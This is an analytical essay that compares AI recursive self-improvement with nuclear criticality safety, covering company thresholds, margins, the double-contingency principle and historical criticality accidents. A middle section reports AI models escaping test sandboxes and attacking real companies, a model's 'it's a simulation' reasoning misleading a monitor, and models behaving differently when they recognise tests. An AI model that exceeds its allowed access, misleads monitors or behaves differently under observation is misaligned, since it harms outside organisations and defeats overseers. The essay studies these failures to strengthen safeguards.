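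The gap between the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the company some warning. It isn't a safety margin in the nuclear sense, because the framework doesn't state how large the gap is or relate it to errors in the tests.

OpenAI might treat uncertainty about self-improvement as it has treated uncertainty about cyber risk. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, and it paused some training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its work on stronger safeguards. If OpenAI applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, doubt would count against a model, as it does when a fuel plant adds two standard deviations to its calculated k, although OpenAI would still decide how much doubt is enough.

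### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. For the second, automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused much of the doubling.

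Because progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles the gain in a year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so their product, called effective compute, rises ninefold. At twice the normal rate, two years of progress fit into one, and effective compute rises 81-fold.

In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic had to clarify that doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, but the company has not found that progress has doubled.

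Anthropic's policy lets it act when it expects a doubling, without waiting to observe one, so its test could trigger sooner than OpenAI's speed test. But to forecast a doubling, Anthropic would need to know how strongly better models speed up research, which is also the weakest part of the estimates of the AI multiplication factor.

Anthropic does not have to stop when it reaches the threshold. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, test its models for harmful tendencies, and keep logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for problems. It also recommends that any developer at this level make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals and that neither outsiders nor its own staff could use them to cause a catastrophe.

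Anthropic promises to delay its own work only in limited circumstances. If it clearly leads the industry, it will wait until it can make that strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until it can match those measures. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. An NRC limit, by contrast, applies to a fuel plant regardless of what other plants do.

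### The buffer Anthropic gave up

The tests in Anthropic's first policy were meant to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous capability. This buffer would last about ten months if effective compute grew ninefold a year, but only about five months if it grew 81-fold a year, so a buffer of this kind provides less time when progress is faster.

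In an October 2024 entry in its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It lacked methods for confidently predicting how far a model was from a dangerous level, so it had used rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

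The new policy replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. The policy also raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six.

Unlike a fuel plant, Anthropic had no benchmark experiments to show that its buffer was large enough.

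From March 2025, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, the full automation of entry-level AI research, which it treated as a separate level below a dramatic acceleration of progress. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later, and its only threshold for automated research concerned the work of large, top-tier teams.

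Version 3.0 kept some of the lower threshold's protection. That threshold had required Anthropic to explain how it was controlling the risk from models with harmful goals, and version 3.0 requires a similar argument once models have enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage. Anthropic had also promised sabotage reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not rely entirely on showing that a model was below the threshold. But Anthropic lost an early warning level just as its models were approaching that level. The July version says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but does not add any.

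### How far below 1 these lines are

The companies' speed tests can be converted into feedback factors using the formula 1/(1 − factor), which gives the eventual speed-up from feedback in Cunningham and colleagues' equations. The formula applies to growth in effective compute as a whole if outside inputs grow steadily and if better algorithms and more computing power raise capability equally. The table uses Anthropic's example of ninefold growth in a normal year. The factors are rough calculations, not the companies' own figures.

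| Speed of progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | AI multiplication factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 0 |
| 2 times normal (Anthropic's line) | 81-fold | 0.5 |
| 2.3 times normal | about 150-fold | 0.56 |
| 5 times normal (OpenAI's Critical line) | about 59,000-fold | 0.8 |

On these assumptions, both speed tests would detect a feedback loop while it was still too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic's test leaves a margin of 0.5 below 1 and OpenAI's leaves 0.2, both much larger than a fuel plant's usual administrative margin of 0.05.

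But this margin is useful only if the factor rises slowly, because progress, like a neutron count, takes time to settle at its new level. If the factor rose from 0.4 to 1.1 within a few months, the loop could become self-sustaining before progress had doubled.

The earlier estimate of about 0.56 is slightly above Anthropic's threshold. Since Anthropic has not found a doubling, either the estimate is too high or the full speed-up has not happened yet.

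### What the companies have measured

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of its AI research Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a figure of 26 per cent for August 2026. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude had led under 1 per cent in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings.

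The index rose very quickly, but it can't be used to calculate how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude completed that 26 per cent instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude led no tasks but helped people do every task in half the time, research would go twice as fast and the index would be zero.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set research priorities. In OpenAI's figures, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The announcement does not show whether OpenAI has reached its High level, which depends on how much AI helps researchers, not on how long a task it can complete.

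Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has proposed a value of these measures that would trigger a limit. Nobody knows what value of the automation index, if any, corresponds to self-sustaining acceleration.

Anthropic's more direct evidence on the twofold threshold is also uncertain. In its August 2026 risk report, the company concluded that the pace of progress had not doubled, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's threshold stays at twice the normal rate however uncertain the measurement is, whereas a fuel plant that lost confidence in its calculations would have to lower its limit or improve its evidence.

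In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It relied partly on a staff survey. In an outside review, METR (2026) thought the survey showed little because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR reviewed a later draft in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and no longer objected to how Anthropic had presented the evidence.

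METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. Its main criticism of the argument was that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it, so it asked Anthropic to publish measures that would give earlier warning.

### Measures that could give earlier warning

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. Some are meant to show what AI could do before companies rely on it. For example, researchers could give the same tasks to people, AI systems and mixed teams. If AI did best working alone, this would suggest that more automation was possible. Such trials are expensive, and their results depend on the people's skill and the choice of tasks.

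Companies could also track how much automation has already happened by reporting how researchers spend their time, what share of computing power goes to each activity, and how much of the research budget goes to computing power instead of staff. Chan and colleagues think the spending and computing figures would be fairly easy to collect. Governments could receive commercially sensitive figures in confidence or publish only industry totals.

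They also want to measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. One way is to compare defect rates in AI-produced code or analysis after different amounts of human review. Another is to instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment in a safe setting and record how often the company's checks catch the sabotage.

The measures are more informative together. For example, a rise in both the number of high-stakes decisions involving AI and the number of defects in its work would be more worrying than either change alone. But as with the companies' own figures, there is no agreed value at which anyone would have to stop. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that tests of research skill may show that automation is getting closer but not how close it is.

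### Why developers prefer conditional limits

Developers have some good reasons not to adopt a fixed limit. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be sufficient. A limit based on a poor measure could stop harmless work and miss dangerous work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a 2025 workshop where experts discussed whether AI's role in research pointed to rapid acceleration. Some observers regard that role as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

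Anthropic's other reason is competition. Its previous policy, set out in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. GovAI thinks admitting such constraints is better than leaving in place promises the company would not keep.

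This argument has some force, but it means the limit becomes weaker when competition is strongest. A fuel plant may save money by running closer to its limit, but it gains nothing by going critical, which would endanger workers and interrupt production. An AI developer that stays below its limit, by contrast, gives up faster progress, possibly to a rival.

OpenAI is trying to build something close to what its Critical level describes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that slowing development would probably be good if it could be done effectively.

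The companies also decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group makes a recommendation that the leadership can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report, with board approval required in some cases. In nuclear power, the NRC must approve a plant's margin, and it does not profit from the plant's output. Giving an independent body the same role in AI would take the decision away from companies that have an incentive to continue, though it would not solve the measurement problem.

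### Speed limits, delays and bans

Ord lists stricter options for laws, industry standards or company policies, including a cap on how much capability may increase per month, compulsory pauses at certain capability levels and bans on some forms of recursive self-improvement. He argues that faster AI progress could outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from moderately powerful ones, and a single AI system with harmful goals could pass them on to all its successors.

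A monthly speed limit would be hard to enforce with existing measures of AI progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows about 20 per cent a month, which is equivalent to 1.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Twice that rate is 2.4 points a month. Since consecutive models can differ by only a point, and companies release them at irregular intervals, regulators would probably have to average over several months, and by then some of the progress they wanted to prevent would already have happened.

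One proposal that Bodkin and colleagues cite is a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. This would not require such precise measurement. Suppose each round of improvement multiplies earlier gains by 1.5. With one round a month, the total gain in a year is about 130-fold. If the company must wait an extra six months in every round, the gain is only about twofold. The multiplication factor is still above 1, so the delay doesn't make the loop subcritical, but it gives people more time to notice what is happening. Others propose caps on computing power for research into new capabilities, though the critical amount of computing power is unknown.

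Bans also need a clear definition of what they prohibit. In 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that no AI system should be able to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". That standard might allow a researcher to approve thousands of lines of AI-written code without understanding them. A survey of 25 AI researchers also found doubts about strict rules. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but one warned that the more concrete a red line became, the less it would have to do with an intelligence explosion.

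Bodkin and colleagues propose a limit based on human understanding. Independent auditors would select an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release work.

The auditors would not need to know the AI multiplication factor, and they could find a problem before progress visibly accelerated. However, they would have to choose a passing grade, and a laboratory whose staff understood everything they built could pass every audit while its multiplication factor rose above 1.

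## Requiring two independent failures before an accident

A limit on k, or on the mass in a tank, works only while people and equipment keep to it. Scales drift, seals leak and workers lose count, so criticality engineers assume that any safeguard may fail and design the process so that one failure cannot cause an accident. This is called the double-contingency principle. AI developers could use the part of it that concerns how safeguards fail, even if they do not know their multiplication factor.

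### Unlikely, independent and concurrent

Under the current wording of the American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard ANSI/ANS-8.1, designers should make sure that a criticality accident could happen only after "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions" (repeated in ANS, 2026, a reply to an inquiry). Such a change, also called a contingency, might be an extra batch of uranium in a vessel, or water where there should be none.

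NRC guidance defines an unlikely change as one that a plant should expect rarely or never during its lifetime. If one happens, the plant should generally treat it as a sign of a design flaw and correct the flaw. Regular events don't count as unlikely, although an improbable combination of them might. Plants should judge whether a change is unlikely from features of their controls, such as how much margin they leave and what might wear them out, and not from opinion alone.

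How precisely a plant describes a change also affects whether it can call the change unlikely. DOE (1999), a U.S. Department of Energy standard, recommends writing "double batching" instead of "overbatch" if two batches are the most that could credibly end up together. A worker will probably put a few grams too many in a vessel at some point, so a plant cannot call every overbatch unlikely. It may be able to call a full second batch unlikely, and can then check that the vessel would stay subcritical with two batches.

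Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more likely, and no credible event could cause both. The NRC generally does not accept related actions by the same person, or with the same equipment, as independent. It also doubts that two samples from the same tank are independent enough to count as the two protections.

Two changes are "concurrent" if the second happens while the effect of the first persists, even if they begin at different times. The chance of a double failure therefore depends heavily on how quickly a plant notices and repairs the first one. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail about once in 50 years. If every failure goes unnoticed for a year, both will be down at the same time about once in 1,250 years. If staff find and repair each failure within a day, this will happen about once in 450,000 years.

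The principle requires two unlikely changes before an accident, not necessarily two controls. One very robust control can be enough if no credible failure would defeat it. An example is a narrow tank with thick steel walls in a place where nothing corrodes it. A process that could go critical in several ways may need many controls, because each way must require at least two unlikely changes.

### A dry box and a second batch

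Suppose workers handle highly enriched uranium oxide powder in a glovebox, a sealed box with attached gloves for reaching inside. The box may hold only one batch at a time, with at most 450 grams of uranium-235, and dry nitrogen keeps moisture out. The plant relies on limits on both mass and water.

| Condition | Uranium-235 in the box | Smallest critical mass in that condition | Can it go critical? |
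|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 450 g, dry | more than 25 kg | No |
| A worker adds a second batch | 900 g, dry | more than 25 kg | No |
| Water floods the box | 450 g, wet | about 800 g | No |
| Both | 900 g, wet | about 800 g | Yes |

Neither error alone is enough to cause an accident. The plant would still have to calculate k for the second and third rows and show that both values were below its upper subcritical limit.

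The two errors must also have separate causes. A fire could cause both if workers put a second batch in the box to get it out of the way and firefighters then sprayed the room. The plant would have to make that sequence very unlikely, for example by storing waiting batches elsewhere.

NRC guidance gives a similar glovebox as an acceptable example. The box is airtight and has sloped ventilation ducts, and workers log every transfer in a computer system that sounds an alarm if the mass goes over the limit. The agency prefers to limit two different properties, as this example does, because two controls on the same property are hard to make fully independent.

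Under the 360-gram limit on uranium in solution described earlier, one extra batch is safe, but two bring the total to 1,080 grams, well above the critical mass. An accident therefore takes two batching errors, but NRC guidance rejects this arrangement if a single operator makes the transfers, because the errors might not be independent. Whatever caused the first, such as tiredness or a misread log, could easily cause the second. Relying on mass alone can be acceptable if two people confirm every transfer and an accident would require them to exceed the limit several times.

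The guidance also rejects subjective checks, such as an operator confirming that a tank is "essentially empty", and double walls with no way to detect a leak between them. It likewise rejects one plant's assumption that a pump would break down before a dangerous amount of uranium collected in its oil, although nobody had ever seen this happen.

### Recommended by the standard, required by the rules

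ANSI/ANS-8.1 requires a plant to determine that a process will be subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions ("shall"), but only recommends that designs follow the double-contingency principle ("should"). The principle is one of seven technical practices that help a plant meet the requirement.

This order makes sense because counting safeguards is only a means of preventing an accident. A plant may be safe without two contingencies, for example if the whole site holds less than a minimum critical mass. Two controls may also be too few, or too weak, to keep a process subcritical.

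A companion standard, ANS-8.10, allows processes in which a single unlikely change could cause an accident, if people are well protected. The shielding must limit the dose to anyone outside it to 10 rem, a tenth of the 100-rem threshold for a high-consequence dose to a worker under US rules. ANS adds that plants should keep such processes to a minimum, and the exemption ends as soon as someone has to enter the shielded area, such as for maintenance.

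US regulations are stricter. Under 10 CFR 70.64, the design of new fuel facilities and processes must follow the double-contingency principle, and many older plants have committed to it in their licences. The rule allows exceptions, but the NRC expects them to be extremely rare and wants a convincing demonstration that following the principle is impracticable.

A separate NRC regulation, 10 CFR 70.61, sets the results that plants must achieve. Paragraph (b) requires them to make accidents with severe consequences "highly unlikely" or to limit the harm. Paragraph (d) requires every process to stay subcritical and makes prevention the main means of protection.

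The NRC wrote paragraph (d), on criticality, partly because the industry asked it not to classify criticality accidents as high-consequence events or attach numerical likelihoods to double contingency. The NRC took criticality out of paragraph (b), but paragraph (d) turned out to be stricter, because shielding the workers is not enough to satisfy it.

A plant can meet 70.61 by following the principle if it formally identifies the controls it relies on, shows that the process stays subcritical by an adequate margin after either contingency, and uses controls reliable enough to make each contingency unlikely. The second condition will be the hardest to apply to AI, because it requires a value of k for the process after a contingency has occurred.

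### Evaporators that had failed before

NRC's *NMSS-0021*, an entry in the agency's list of generic safety issues, describes errors that inspectors found in how gaseous diffusion plants applied the principle. These plants enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. They had named certain "unlikely events" as one of their two contingencies without setting up a specific control to make those events unlikely.

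At the plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, the event was the failure of a bank of evaporators. The evaporators had failed before, so the plant's own records contradicted its claim.

The NRC's objection applied to more than the evaporators. Apart from outside events such as earthquakes and floods, few things are unlikely in themselves. A tank overflow is unlikely because the tank has a working level alarm and someone responds to it. If the plant never lists the alarm as a safety control, maintenance staff may not test it, and an engineer may remove it during an upgrade without asking what depended on it. An overflow could then become likely while the safety documents still described it as unlikely.

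The licensee asked the American National Standards Institute whether the NRC had read the standard correctly. The institute agreed with the NRC that an unlikely event cannot serve as a contingency in this way. The NRC judged that the issue had low safety significance and was confined to the diffusion plants. In January 2001 it was preparing a letter to the plants, but it then dropped the issue, partly because new rules would require licensees to identify the items they relied on for safety.

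### When barriers share a cause

Two barriers that each fail 1 time in 100 will both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, that cause alone will make both fail 1 time in 1,000. Separate failures add a little less than 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1 in 925.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two barriers both fail | Three barriers all fail |
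|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The last column assumes that the common cause defeats all three barriers. A third barrier makes the system 100 times safer in the first row but makes almost no difference in the third, where the plant would do better to look for the shared cause. Even when only 1 failure in 100 has a common cause, the chance of losing both barriers in a two-barrier system doubles.

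Plants rarely have the data for such a calculation. DOE advises reviewers not to worry about numerical probabilities of human failure, and describes most figures for equipment failure as subjective. Reviewers instead use professional judgement to decide whether an event is unlikely. But the arithmetic still explains why NRC rules favour varied controls. A thick wall and a weighing procedure share fewer causes of failure than two weighing procedures do.

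### Barriers around an AI research programme

To apply the principle to AI research, a laboratory would first have to list the changes that could strengthen its feedback loop. Four obvious ones are more autonomy for AI systems, more computing power, shorter development cycles, and more sharing between laboratories. These changes have different effects in Burtsev's model, which puts the threshold at a reproduction number of 1.

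| Change | Effect in Burtsev's model | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do more research on their own | Raises the reproduction number if more of their work reaches the next model | People approve AI-produced work before it goes into a new model |
| More computing power | Speeds up progress, but raises the number only if it also strengthens the feedback | A cap on computing power for AI research agents |
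| Shorter development cycles | Make gains compound faster above 1, without changing the number | A compulsory delay before a new model may do research |
| More sharing of results | Can bring a group of laboratories above 1 together | Restrictions on access to new methods and models |

An AI system that works autonomously adds little to the feedback loop if most of its results fail testing. The loop can be strong even in a laboratory with many human researchers if they check and adopt AI-produced work efficiently.

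The first problem with applying the principle is that developers plan most of these changes and spend a great deal of money on them, so they are not unlikely. At a nuclear plant, anything that happens by design is part of normal conditions, under which the process must be subcritical. An AI laboratory therefore could not count growing autonomy as one of its two contingencies. It could count the failure of a safeguard, such as AI agents getting several times more computing power than the cap allows, if controls made this unlikely.

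The changes also cause one another, whereas water leaking into a glovebox doesn't make anyone add a second batch. When a model becomes more capable, staff trust it with more of the work. It finishes that work sooner, which shortens the development cycle, and it produces more code than people can read, so approval may become a formality.

Safeguards can also share causes of failure. The same executives may set the computing cap, the delay and the rules for review, and they could relax all three in response to one impressive release by a competitor. If the same AI model writes research code, reviews it and allocates computing power, a flaw in that model could weaken every barrier it is involved in.

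An AI laboratory could make such failures less likely by separating responsibilities. For example, an outside cloud provider could enforce the computing cap, and the reviewers could report to someone other than the head of research. In a similar nuclear example that the NRC accepts, two operators take separate samples before workers pump solution from a narrow vessel to a wide one, and a laboratory analyses the samples by different methods. The area supervisor keeps the key to the pump, and a detector on the pipe closes a valve if the solution is too concentrated.

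A laboratory can set up any of these arrangements without a value for the AI multiplication factor. To meet the complete principle, it would have to show that the factor stays below 1 when either safeguard fails. No laboratory can show this, because current estimates range from well below 1 to above it. A laboratory can only check whether one event would remove all its safeguards, which is still useful.

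### One contractor and four companies

In 2026, four competing AI developers had safety failures with a single origin. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all used Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills. The tests were meant to run in simulated networks, but some of those networks were connected to the internet, and models broke into real organisations' systems.

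Meta learned from Irregular that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems, Griffin and Metz reported in August in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Google's Gemini had accessed three companies' systems in May, but Google heard of it only at the end of July and confirmed it publicly in September, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that the Meta case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Irregular said the same of the Google case, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026); OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was separate.

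These were containment failures during tests and did not involve models improving themselves, but they show how safeguards at AI companies can fail together. Someone who examined each developer separately might have thought that the four companies had independent test systems, when all of them depended on one contractor's set-up.

The tests also came close to relying on a single barrier. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, as is standard when measuring what a model can do. The isolated network was supposed to make this safe. When the isolation failed, the only barrier left was the model's own judgement. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended.

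Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company invented a name for a fictional target and checked that no real company used it. The check missed a little-known website with that name, and a few models then targeted the real site because they could reach it. The same contractor was responsible for both the choice of name and the network settings, so the two protections were not independent. A shared name wasn't necessary for a model to reach a real company either, since Gemini reached two of its three companies through information it found by searching the web.

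Irregular adds that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. This is a rate per run, so at 1 in 10,000, a developer that carries out 100,000 runs should expect about ten incidents. Anthropic's first review covered roughly 141,000 runs and found six in which Claude had attacked outside systems, or about 1 in 23,500. The NRC's definition of an unlikely change is based on the lifetime of the facility, so a failure that has already happened six times would not qualify as unlikely, just as the Portsmouth evaporators did not.

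The delay in detection matters too because, in nuclear terms, a second failure counts as concurrent if it happens while the first safeguard is still broken. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, seven months later, because its first search had missed some of the transcripts. Irregular says monitoring was difficult because the models had been told to carry out attacks, so even their legitimate actions looked suspicious.

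### Barriers that can be persuaded

Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious one, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to make the same error and conclude that no real harm was taking place.

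This common cause of failure has no good nuclear equivalent, because a plutonium solution can corrode a detector but can't deliberately make it report an empty tank. Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour, and the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have stopped all three incidents. A laboratory should therefore prefer checks that work in different ways, including at least one that doesn't depend on the model's account of what it is doing.

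The model's judgement was also an unreliable barrier. Google said Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real. One of Anthropic's research models also stopped at that point, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the test from points before that decision. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been luck. Such a model, like the pump that was supposed to break down in time, cannot count as a control until someone has shown how it behaves when things go wrong.

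Testing it is hard because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, and did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have behaved better in a real network. In another test, a model might behave well because it suspects someone is watching. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

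Uranium has the same properties in an experiment as in a factory, so a benchmark measured at Oak Ridge can support a factory's limit. An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a developer can't infer from test results how often the model would get past a safeguard in real research. The developer also can't assume that a second safeguard tested in the same way would fail at different times, because a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the other.

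### Laboratories that are subcritical alone

Laboratories can cross the threshold as a group even if each one stays below it, much as containers of fissile material can go critical together by exchanging neutrons. Burtsev shows how by giving each laboratory one reproduction number for the gains it gets from its own work and separate numbers for the gains it receives from the rest.

Suppose two laboratories each have an internal number of 0.6, and each improvement at one also produces 0.5 of an improvement at the other. A gain of 1 at laboratory A then leads to gains of 0.6 at A and 0.5 at B in the next round, a total of 1.1. The following table continues the process and compares it with A working alone.

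| Round | Gain at A | Gain at B | Both together | A in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 | 0.01 |

The combined number is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the gains grow by 10 per cent a round. If the laboratories passed on only 0.3, the combined number would be 0.9 and the gains would fade. Raising sharing from 0.3 to 0.5 would therefore push the pair over the threshold even if neither internal number changed.

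For laboratories that are not identical, Burtsev puts all the numbers in a matrix and calculates its spectral radius, the factor by which improvements across all the laboratories eventually grow or shrink each round. He states the result for laboratories that exchange improvements without delay. With more laboratories, weaker links are enough to push the combined number above 1. If five laboratories each have an internal number of 0.6 and pass on 0.11 to each of the other four, the combined number is 0.6 + 4 × 0.11 = 1.04.

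However, the gains have to pass in both directions. If A passes 0.5 to B and B passes nothing back, the gain at B peaks at 0.6 in the second round and then dies away, because the combined number is still only 0.6. A laboratory that publishes its methods but learns nothing from its rivals does not form a loop with them.

Burtsev uses invented values to compare several ways of organising AI research. In one scenario, three laboratories share little, the leader starts with an internal number of exactly 1, and the first artificial superintelligence appears about six years after the first AGI. In another, three laboratories all have internal numbers below 1 but share a great deal, and the interval is less than three years, even though they put in 20 per cent less research effort.

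No one has measured how much an improvement at one real laboratory contributes to research at another. A company could in principle estimate its internal multiplication factor from its own records, but estimating the transfer between companies would require records that competitors keep from one another. A regulator with access to all of these records would be better able to notice that the group's combined factor was approaching 1.

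## How criticality limits have been broken

Plants that limited the mass, shape or concentration of their fissile material have still had criticality accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 accidental chain reactions between 1945 and 1999, excluding those in large power reactors. Thirty-eight happened in experiments and small reactors, where people deliberately worked at or near k = 1. The other 22 happened in process plants, which are supposed to stay well below 1.

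### Twenty-two accidents in process plants

All but one of the plant accidents involved solutions or slurries (liquids carrying solid particles). The exception involved plutonium metal. None involved material in storage or transport. Solutions have a smaller critical mass than metal, and *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a white paper from the American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division, points out that they also leak and flow into places nobody planned for.

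Nine people died in the plant accidents, and three survivors lost limbs. Accidents in experiments and small reactors killed another 12.

| Period | Plant accidents | Where | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1956 | 1 | Soviet Union | 0 |
| 1957–1965 | 15 | Soviet Union 9, United States 6 | 6 |
| 1966–1978 | 4 | Soviet Union 2, United States 1, United Kingdom 1 | 1 |
| 1979–1999 | 2 | Russia 1, Japan 1 | 2 |

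Most of the accidents happened while production of fissile material was growing fast. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the later fall in accidents to lessons from the earlier ones, which led to safer vessels, specialist staff, written standards and more attention from managers. This is plausible, but the accident counts aren't adjusted for how much material plants handled in each period, so we can't tell from them how much of the fall came from better practice.

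The last criticality accident at a plant in the United States was in Idaho in October 1978, and the last at a plant anywhere was at Tokaimura, Japan, in September 1999. In a March webinar notice, ANS (2026) still counted 22 accidents, the latest in 1999. That total excludes accidents in experiments and reactors.

### A leak test at Oak Ridge, 1958

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recovered highly enriched uranium from waste by dissolving it in acid. One wing stored the solution in vessels five inches (127 millimetres) wide. The vessels' width and spacing served as the criticality limit, because they kept the intended solutions from going critical.

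In June 1958, the plant shut down to inventory its uranium. Staff took apart three of the narrow vessels, cleaned and reassembled them, and then had to fill them with water to check for leaks. A neighbouring wing had already restarted, and uranium solution from it was leaking through a valve into one of the vessels.

At about 1 a.m. on 16 June, a supervisor noticed solution in a glass pipe connected to the vessels and told an operator to drain it. At 5 a.m. there was solution in the pipe again. They closed the valve beside the pipe and drained it a second time, but did not trace the solution back to the other wing. Accounts differ on whether the supervisor told his replacement about the solution at 7 a.m., and the log did not mention it.

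Another supervisor, who arrived at 8 a.m., knew that staff had cleaned the vessels and that his wing had not restarted, so he saw no need to check the level indicators or which valves were open. He did tell his operators to check the valve from the other wing, but the leak continued until one of them fully closed that valve at about 1:30 p.m.

Shortly before 2 p.m., the operators began draining the vessels into a 55-gallon drum, which was more than four times as wide as the vessels. The uranium solution came out ahead of the water. An operator with six years' experience stood by the drum to watch for anything unusual but apparently did not notice the yellow liquid running into it. At about 2:05 he saw yellow-brown fumes and stepped back, and a blue flash followed within seconds.

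The drum then held about 56 litres of solution with 2.1 kilograms of uranium-235, in a layer 23 centimetres deep. Water kept flowing in, and after about 20 minutes it had diluted the solution enough to stop the reaction. Eight people received doses between 29 and 461 rem, five of them about 300 rem or more. None of them died in the following months, and McLaughlin and colleagues credit the prompt evacuation with saving at least one life. The plant was running again within three days.

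### The wrong bottle at Wood River Junction, 1964

A plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, began recovering uranium from scrap in March 1964. It used the solvent trichloroethane to clean the uranium solution. The designers expected each batch of solvent to last at least six months, but it lasted about a week. The used solvent contained a little uranium, which the staff wanted to recover.

Operators recovered uranium from used solvent by shaking the solvent with sodium carbonate in 11-litre bottles only five inches wide. This was slow, and on 16 July, when a lot of used solvent had built up, a supervisor let one operator wash it in a tank 18 inches wide instead, provided that the solvent contained no more than 800 parts per million of uranium. The operator told a colleague on another shift, and both began using the tank. The plant's licence did not cover washing the solvent by any method.

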